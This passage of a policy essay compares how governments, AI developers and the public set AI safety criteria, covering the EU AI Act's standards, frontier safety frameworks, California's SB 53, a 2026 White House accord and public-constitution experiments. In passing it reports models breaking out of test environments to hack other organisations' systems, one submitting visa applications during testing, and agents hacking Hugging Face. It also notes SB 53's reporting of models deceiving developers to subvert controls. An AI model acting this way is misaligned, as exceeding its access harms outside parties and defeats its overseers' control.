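Yet the Commission had told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications, because it valued the standards process for reflecting the state of the art and the consensus of industry and society, and because it remained committed to helping JTC 21 finish. It was worried about the delays but preferred to fill the gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

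This restraint has some merit, since a common specification might last only until the committee delivered its standard. But a reserve power also works as a threat, because developers who know that officials will otherwise choose the limit have a reason to settle in the committee. The threat is much weaker once officials announce that they have no plans to use the power.

*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, warns that extending common specifications to more product laws before the EU reforms its standards system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty, and that the copyright problems remain unsolved. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) deals with common specifications in six such laws, but not in the AI Act. The Commission proposed the wider reform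 in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the reform would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications as a back-up. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) lists the introduction of common specifications into EU law among the challenges that led to the revision, along with uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards.

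### How the Commission overruled an international standard

The Commission has been more willing to reject others' standards than to write its own. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, had already gone through the ISO and IEC consensus process. The Commission examined whether following it should count as meeting Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It found the standard unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective.

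ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company could wrongly reject 5,000 applicants with little effect on its objectives, because few of them would find out why they did not get an interview. Under the Act's definition, the company has to manage the harm to those applicants. The difference is partial, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their systems affect individuals.

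This is a clear but limited case of public law prevailing over an international consensus. Companies may still use ISO/IEC 42001 for other purposes, and the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the replacement, EN 18286, which they produced by consensus. The law set the standard's purpose, and a committee worked out the details. ANEC asks for much the same division in its position on the reform, calling standardisation "a technical tool that follows political decisions". It is too early to know whether the new standard protects job applicants any better, because the rules for recruitment software do not apply yet.

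### Imposition by law and imposition by power

Governments can impose criteria without making law in any democratic sense. A democratic legislature acts under a constitution, sets general rules in public, and answers to courts and elections afterwards. Other bodies can impose criteria only because they are too powerful for people to refuse. The case for public authorities depends on criteria being imposed in the first way, so it does not cover everything a government does.

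The 2026 amendments to the AI Act are an example of criteria imposed by law. The Commission proposed them, two EU advisory committees gave opinions, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council agreed on 29 June. The final text includes 47 recitals explaining the changes. Anyone who objects to the amendments can find out which parties and governments supported them.

China's system is also public and general, and often more specific. Its standardisation law separates recommended standards from mandatory ones, which government departments organise and the State Council approves or authorises. A mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, sets numerical limits of a kind that European law leaves open. In tests on sample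 questions, a model should refuse at least 95% of those it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Companies take part in the committee's work, but the state decides the standards' purpose.

A Chinese model must avoid certain content, including incitement to subvert state power and anything contrary to "core socialist values". The percentages are clear, and a developer can test against them. But the public cannot vote out the officials who chose the categories, and the courts are not independent of the ruling party. China's example therefore supports the claim that a state can set precise criteria, but not the claim that criteria are legitimate because a state set them.

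A government can also impose criteria as a customer. If a ministry buys only hiring software that wrongly rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants, developers who want the contract will meet that limit without a new law. This is usually acceptable, because a public buyer should care about what it buys and a developer that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else.

In a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the US Defense Department wanted to be free to use the company's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can also keep a firm's products out of defence contractors' work. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures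 in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The department could appeal to the same principle as ANEC and BEUC, that elected governments rather than private companies should decide which uses of a technology are acceptable. That is a good argument for a statute on military AI but a weaker one for pressuring a single supplier. Ending a contract is a customer's decision, but discouraging other firms from using the product is closer to regulating without a general rule that Congress has debated. The dispute also shows that a government can use its purchasing power to remove safety restrictions as well as to add them.

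### Expertise and lobbying

Public authorities know less about AI than the companies they regulate. The Commission chose to assess the AI Act's standards with its own staff instead of the outside consultants it often uses. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. This shows that a small team can criticise a draft, which is much easier than writing one.

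Even *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation* (Micklitz, 2023), a study commissioned by the consumer groups ANEC and BEUC, starts from the premise that there is no viable alternative to technical standards and that writing them requires the AI industry's expertise.

Developers know best how to build a reference set of applications and how much it would cost to lower the error rate from 8% to 5%, but officials do not need to defer to them on whether the improvement is worth the cost. Officials do need to understand what developers tell them well enough to notice exaggeration, which takes some expertise, but less than building the software. ANEC and BEUC would support officials with a permanent board in the Commission that combined technical knowledge with other disciplines.

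Lobbying is a harder problem. A large developer that loses an argument in a committee can send its lobbyists to the Commission, the Parliament and 27 governments, and job applicants have no comparable staff. Moving the decision to a public authority changes where companies apply pressure but does not remove it. Public bodies do have the advantage of usually operating under stricter rules. In its complaint, Corporate Europe Observatory asks for standards committees to follow transparency and balance rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. Such rules make influence easier to see, although they do not make the two sides equally strong.

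### Executive discretion and political swings

Common specifications are also less democratic than the phrase "public authority" suggests. The Commission would draft them and national officials would vote on them. The Parliament could object that the Commission had exceeded its powers, but could not veto the text. Voters would therefore have only indirect influence over a limit on wrongful rejections adopted this way. The Commission would also decide for itself whether the standards were inadequate enough to justify stepping in.

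Courts and legislators place some checks on that discretion. EU courts can annul a Commission act, which they cannot do to a harmonised standard. Legislators can also take powers back. In 2026 they removed the Commission's power to approve, by a binding act, codes of practice for general-purpose models, on the ground that such powers should exist only where strictly necessary. They left the Commission's reserve power under Article 41 unchanged, so it at least still has their consent.

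Elected bodies can also change rules shortly before they take effect. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendments were published on 24 July, nine days earlier. A developer of CV-sorting software that had prepared on time would already have spent money on compliance when the amendments delayed the rules by 16 months. Critics on both sides were dissatisfied with the changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act overregulation and the amendments "more cosmetic than real". Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the amendments removed machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly.

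Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift truck whose AI system is supposed to detect people and brake. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the EU's machinery law. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. So no committee standard on braking, however good, could have protected the forklift driver from this political decision. The wider delay arose partly because politicians had made the Act depend on standards that the committees had not finished.

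## The case for criteria written by AI developers

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, and more than three years passed before the first harmonised standard had legal effect under the AI Act. Developers replace their leading models several times in that span. People who want developers to write the safety criteria for the most capable models begin their argument with this difference in speed.

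Supporters of developer-written criteria also argue that developers are the first to learn what a new model can do. A company can test a model during training, months before outsiders can use it. If its staff find a dangerous capability that its predecessor lacked, they can add a safeguard before release, while a committee would still be writing rules for the previous model.

When a test stops working, a company can also replace it without a ballot of national bodies or a vote in parliament. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made a related point in September 2026 when he said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Johnson was resisting calls for legislation at the time, but the worry about outdated rules is reasonable.

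Developers can also try out a safeguard before anyone knows whether it should be required of all developers. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could operate a computer for its user, with its strictest safeguards yet against helping users with biological weapons. The company had no definite proof that the system was dangerous enough to need them, and no law required them. If such a safeguard blocks too many biology students, the company can adjust it, and legislators can learn from the mistake with little harm done. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Thom Tillis suggested something similar. He wanted to find out which "self-imposed regs" the industry could work within, and thought the results could guide state legislatures.

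These are good reasons to let developers write the first draft of a criterion and design the tests, but weaker reasons to let them make the final decision on how much risk other people should bear.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Developers set out their criteria in frontier safety frameworks. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), each framework defines capability thresholds and commits the developer to particular safeguards once a model crosses one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example.

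OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Software that wrongly rejects job applicants is therefore out of scope, however many people it rejects. OpenAI tracks three areas closely: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold.

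- **Threshold.** A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021.
- **Test.** Staff run automated tests, which they can repeat often, and add slower studies with experts where they need more evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and advises on whether the model has crossed the threshold.
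- **Response.** OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well.

The important words here are "meaningful" and "sufficiently". Suppose that 100 novices attempt a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon, and 10 succeed with the older tools while 25 succeed with the model. The study measures a gain of 15 percentage points, but OpenAI's staff and managers must decide whether that gain is meaningful. The provider of CV-sorting software would make a similar decision if a standard required it to set an "appropriate" limit.

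Other companies also make this judgement themselves. Singhal points out that Meta commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides which levels are acceptable.

### Who can change the framework

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the framework, the company's leadership decides on them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outsiders may advise but have no vote. Other developers follow similar practices, though Meta invites external specialists to the workshops where it identifies new catastrophic outcomes.

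The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework was itself a disputed revision. It stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. OpenAI said it would instead address this risk through its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This policy has some logic, since withholding a capability does less good once a competitor offers it to everyone.

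Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, compared the new text with the old one and found a change that OpenAI's summary had left out. OpenAI had previously committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models (versions with extra training for a particular purpose), but the new text limited this commitment to models whose weights it planned to release. Adler accused OpenAI of quietly reducing its safety commitments.

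Adler could find the change only because both versions were public, which counts in favour of written frameworks. But all he could do was complain. On a standards committee, a developer that wanted to drop a test would have had to persuade or outvote other members, whereas a company can loosen a criterion in its own framework as quickly as it can tighten one.

### What California's SB 53 adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made these voluntary documents a legal requirement from January 2026. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1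 billion in damage.

The company must describe its thresholds, how it assesses models against them and what safeguards it applies. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new text with a justification. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Singhal explains that these include a model deceiving its developer outside a test to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

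SB 53 leaves the thresholds to developers. Suppose one developer's framework requires extra safeguards when a model raises novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, and another's at 40. If each company tests a model that adds 25 points, only the first must apply the safeguards, although the danger is the same. Both would comply with the law. The first could also raise its threshold to 40 points for later models, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

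SB 53 lets developers write their own safety criteria and gives the state power to make them comply. That may make companies' promises vaguer, because a promise to do what is "appropriate" is hard to break. Singhal's argument that laws of this kind reinforce developers' control instead of correcting it seems too harsh. A company that made a material change like the one Adler noticed would now have to explain it, and would risk a penalty if it ignored a test it had promised to run.

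### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after California's governor signed SB 53, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and chief executives Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

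The two-page text contains four commitments. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes much of the wording. The text set no dates, so the administration's AI task force agreed deadlines with the companies on 3 December. The table lists each commitment with its deadlines, which come from a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

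| Commitment in the accord | Deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and keep the model from hacking into systems | Announce a roadmap and timeline for the controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards for them in place by 31 January 2027 |
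| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and ensures that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a committee meeting by 31 January 2027 |

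Stan notes that the auditors don't have to finish their work by a set date. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

The commitment on minimum internal standards does not name an author, but the developers write the criteria whether each company sets its own or they agree on a shared text. Each company made the commitment individually, and the standards are "internal", so the natural reading is that each company writes its own. The six also agreed in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which may produce a shared text.

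The commitment on hacking supports the argument from speed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Meta's disclosure came in August and one of Anthropic's in September, so the industry made the commitment within weeks of these disclosures. However, it is much easier to promise that models will not hack into systems than to write a test that shows this.

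Only six companies signed. Amazon and Microsoft did not, although Roll Call reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch before the signing. No smaller developer, consumer group, trade union or independent researcher signed either. The other lunch guests Roll Call mentions were technology executives, members of the Cabinet and Speaker Johnson. In December, task force officials met the same six companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI.

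Smaller developers already had reason to feel left out. In August the administration had agreed a voluntary framework with leading companies for government review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy that the text was secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president to publish it. The accord is at least public, since Trump posted it on social media.

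### Consensus, self-regulation or pressure

All six companies agreed to the accord, but that is not enough for consensus in standards-setting, which requires a process that seeks the views of every party concerned. Nobody asked hospital patients for their views, for example, although they would be affected if a model hacked their hospital's records.

The accord is better described as self-regulation. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that, according to Zuckerberg, the company leaders drafted the list of principles. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies would be "policing each other". The administration announced no way of enforcing it.

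Yet the companies did not act entirely on their own. The president hosted the meeting and signed the text, and a task force led by the Director of National Intelligence agreed on the deadlines with them. The task force also responds to individual incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that its first "action" came after an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. And after the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year, every signatory knew that the administration could hurt a company without passing a law.

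The AI industry also has influence over Trump. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that some of the biggest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. Trump also opposes federal legislation on AI, so the accord gave the companies a milder alternative to regulation and gave him an answer to critics. The accord is probably best described as self-regulation, with the executive branch convening the companies and setting the schedule. Officials do not have to approve the criteria, and Congress has not voted on the deadlines.

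### The bill that one senator stopped

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a mandatory scheme, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. According to Roll Call, the bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to:

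- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release;
- put safety plans in place;
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Companies would still write their own plans, but a public body would set standards that those plans had to meet, which SB 53 does not require.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, so the episode shows little about how a majority of senators would vote. Some Republicans want binding rules, and in an article published that day, Josh Hawley had called for mandatory testing before release.

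Cruz argued that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and he warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". The concern about concentrated power is serious, since officials who can hold up a model can also favour a friendly company. But the accord came out of a closed-door lunch, so it was less open than a bill that senators debated on the floor. The accord's defenders can reply that a voluntary text needs less scrutiny because it binds nobody, although that also makes it a poor substitute for the bill.

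Cruz said he was working with senators from both parties on a separate bill about catastrophic risks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks had stalled by the day of the signing.

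### Judges in their own cause

The main objection to criteria written by developers is the old legal principle that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. A developer loses money by delaying a model, while much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who never bought it. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

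The conflict of interest can affect even honest managers, because a launch date gives them a reason to read an ambiguous test result favourably. According to Duball's summary, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in one of the year's worst incidents. Company emails reportedly showed executives calling for faster testing. This is one newspaper's account of one company, but it describes the kind of failure we would expect if the objection is right.

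Singhal bases the objection on ISO and IEC's guide on safety, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable and treats current social values as the measure of what people should tolerate. Frontier frameworks instead measure a model against limits that the developer chose. Singhal therefore argues that they provide security, meaning the enforcement of an owner's policy, but do not establish safety. The distinction is useful, though Singhal accepts that a good security measure can still make people safer. As with the 5% limit on wrongful rejections, developers can measure how much a model helps a novice but have no special authority to decide how much help is too much.

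The companies have little public support. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted from 17 to 20 September and cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The poll preceded the accord, so it does not measure whether the new commitments reassured anyone.

### Whether outsiders can keep developers honest

Defenders of developer-written criteria can accept that companies have a conflict of interest and still argue that outside checks will contain it.

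Publication is the check on developers' frameworks that takes the least effort. It lets researchers, journalists and rivals compare frameworks and notice when a company weakens one. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish theirs, and the EU's Code of Practice also calls for a written framework. But readers can judge only what the company reports, and they cannot force it to set a lower threshold.

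Outside audits address the problem of readers having to trust a company's own account. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord's audits but objects that the text does not specify who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might assess controls it helped design, or accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that without rules, careful auditors risk losing business to careless ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap they describe is clear from the accord's text.

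The accord asks auditors whether controls operate "as intended", which is a deeper problem that better rules for auditors would not fix. Suppose a company designs a filter to stop 90% of requests for help with a dangerous chemical, and it does. If users make 10,000 such requests, 1,000 get through, yet the auditor can truthfully report that the filter works as intended. Such an audit can catch a developer that breaks its own rules but not one whose rules are too weak.

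Courts can ask whether a company's precautions were good enough. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident argue that the system's autonomy is no defence. Courts also need not accept an industry's usual practice as adequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios, although most tugs did not carry them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

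But liability usually comes after the harm, and a company can pay only what it has. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a developer $200 million and cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The testing would prevent an average of $500 million in harm, so the company ought to do it. But if the company could pay at most $50 billion in damages, the testing would save it only $50 million on average, and it would do better financially by releasing the model without the extra month. The law is also unsettled. According to Duball's summary, Anthropic's share prospectus warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and says it is unclear which laws apply. Liability is therefore a better check on moderate harms with identifiable victims than on the catastrophes that frontier frameworks cover.

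Competition is the least convincing reply. A bank may well avoid a developer whose agents are known to break into other companies' systems, and Trump argued that the signatories would behave because "their companies are at stake". But this only works for dangers that customers notice and care about. If a model serves its customers well but helps a stranger make a weapon, the buyers have little reason to pay to protect third parties. Competition can even weaken safeguards, as OpenAI recognised when it reserved the right to adjust its own in response to a less careful rival. Several developers had publicly called for slower frontier development before the signing, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes industry leaders asking for regulation two weeks earlier. A company that wants to slow down but fears losing customers to its rivals has good reason to want a rule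 that binds all of them.

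## The case for direct participation by the public

People who want the public to help set AI safety criteria usually start from the all-affected principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If the limit on wrongful rejections by a hiring system is 10%, the qualified applicants who never get an interview are harmed. The principle gives them a claim to help choose that limit, whether or not they understand the statistics or have a trade union to take up their case.

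The principle is hard to apply literally. Nobody can list the people a limit will affect before choosing it, because a 10% limit shuts out people whom a 1% limit would let through. Counting everyone the limit might affect avoids this circularity, but for a widely used language model that would mean counting most of humanity. The principle works better when applied proportionally. People with more at stake should get more of a say, and a group with a lot at stake and no say has grounds for complaint.

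### Why committees and governments are not enough

*Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a discussion paper from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, finds that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law. It supports bringing more civil society groups into their committees but says these groups probably could not supply the missing political guidance.

Elected governments have a better claim to make political choices. But an election bundles hundreds of issues, and a vote for a party reveals almost nothing about how many wrongful rejections the voter would accept. Polls help a little, but they give only broad indications of how people judge different proposals (Frazier, 2026, *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*). Elections also exclude people in other countries, so a Kenyan who uses an American model has no vote on the people who regulate it. The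 political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, argues that no government is moving fast enough or has the will or standing to act alone.

The race between developers provides another argument for public participation. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, compares the race to Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and a hunter leaves to catch a hare only after losing faith in the others. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development, but each company, and each government behind it, still has to believe that its rivals will slow down too. Evaluators whom the companies engage, using thresholds the companies wrote, cannot give a rival government that assurance. Landemore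 and Tang want a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments to help provide it.

Randomly chosen members of the public have no stake in keeping any company ahead, which might make an assembly of them more credible than officials. But the US and Chinese governments would both have to trust whoever selected and briefed the members, and the assembly would still need technical evaluators to detect cheating.

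### From being informed to deciding

"Participation" can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to casting a binding vote. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in urban renewal, ranked these possibilities on a ladder in 1969. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are ways of managing people. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because the authority can ignore whatever it hears. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give the public real power. The table applies the ladder to the limit on wrongful rejections.

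| | What job applicants could do | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Read the limit and the reasons for it | Informing |
| Being consulted | Tell the authority which limit they prefer | Consultation |
| Deliberating | Hear experts, argue with each other and recommend a limit | Placation if the authority may ignore them; partnership if it has to negotiate |
| Voting | Choose between limits | Delegated power if the result binds; consultation if it is advisory |

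Deliberation has no rung because the ladder measures power rather than the quality of discussion. An assembly that studies a question for six months and sends advice to a minister may rank below a hasty referendum. Anyone judging a trial of public participation therefore has to ask both how well the participants could think about the question and what their answer could change.

### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

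Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a document that describes how they should behave. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to test whether members of the public could write one. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting language model, which they believe was the first trained on principles from a public process.

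The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant. The researchers then took the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, and reworded them as instructions.

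The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained the evidence, while the other declined to answer. The two models scored almost the same on language and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the relevant facts.

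That result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. The researchers also kept control throughout. They removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, for example, because this kind of training could not give the model a way to report it.

The experiment had little lasting effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited the experiment for it. Anthropic published the present constitution in January 2026 and calls it the ["final authority"](https://www.anthropic.com/constitution) on what Claude should be.

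Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* credits many people inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models. Landemore objects that a small internal team wrote it with a handful of outside experts, and that the tens of millions of people who use Claude had no part in it.

### How the experiment measured agreement

Polis puts people who vote alike into opinion groups, and in this case it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus score rather than simply choosing those with the most votes. The score is high only if every group tends to agree.

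The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the calculation. For each group, add 1 to the number who agree and 2 to the number who voted, then divide the first figure by the second. (The additions make a statement with no votes start at one half.) Multiplying the results for all the groups gives the score:

score = product over groups of (1 + agree) / (2 + votes)

Suppose 150 people vote on three statements, and that they fall into groups of 100 and 50.

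| Statement | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 50 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 73% | 81/102 × 31/52 ≈ 0.47 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 73% | 101/102 × 11/52 ≈ 0.21 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 73% | 61/102 × 51/52 ≈ 0.59 |

An ordinary vote would produce a three-way tie, with 110 people in favour of each statement. A scores well above B because most of the smaller group rejects B. This partly answers a complaint in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, that the process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying by a fraction can only lower a score, so a statement needed roughly 72% support in each group to pass the experiment's cut-off of about 0.72.

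Statement C is more puzzling because it scores higher than A even though 40% of the larger group does not support it. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a fixed total number of supporters, the score is highest when the number from each group is as equal as possible, rather than the percentage. The score also ignores the groups' sizes, so a group of 50 people can count for as much as a group of 100.

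The result also depends heavily on where the software draws the groups. If Polis had put all 150 people in one group, the three statements would have tied again, at 0.73. A minority that does not form its own opinion group has little protection. Suppose six of the voters have disabilities, four in the larger group and two in the smaller, and all six reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement would still score about 0.90. Blair and colleagues propose splitting the voters by their answers to each of the other statements in turn and averaging the results. That would account for many more divisions, but it would still average away the objections of a very small group.

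If voters never had to choose between two principles, no formula can recover that choice from their votes. "Do not reject qualified people" and "do not waste recruiters' time" might both score above 0.9, and the voters would still not have set a limit on wrongful rejections. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

### OpenAI's 2025 trial and what followed

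OpenAI avoided some of this vagueness by asking people about particular answers. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares that document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant received 5 to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons. Participants did not read the Model Spec.

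A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the document, and OpenAI warns that another model might interpret it differently. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

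Researchers used a reasoning model to help turn the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt, so the trial was consultation on Arnstein's ladder. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company changed its wording on political content but declined or deferred proposals on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI justified holding back by saying that people judging single answers do not see wider effects, such as mass political persuasion. This is a good reason not to turn individual preferences directly into rules. But OpenAI could have explained the wider effects to the participants and asked again, and it did not show them the final proposals either.

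Meta's trials involved more discussion. Landemore recounts that in 2022 nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries deliberated in small online groups about bullying in the company's virtual reality platform. Two later forums, each with more than 1,000 people, discussed generative AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on a larger exercise, in which an AI interviewed Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. The users talked about their hopes and fears but were not asked to accept or reject any rule.

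Public bodies have started to hold assemblies on related subjects. In autumn 2026, about 65 Brussels residents are discussing responsible digital technology. Their recommendations will go to the regional government, according to Hannaert (2026) in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants international AI governance to include community assemblies and global deliberation.

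### Whether lay people can set technical thresholds

Few randomly chosen people could judge whether a reference set of applications is large enough, or whether a 15-point gain in a study of novices indicates danger. Supporters of participation mostly agree, and propose that the public decide how much risk is acceptable and that experts design the tests.

The essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that assemblies state what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and later review whether institutions acted accordingly. Experts would diagnose technical incidents, because that work must be fast and sometimes secret. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set beforehand. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models, combining the public's wishes with expert knowledge.

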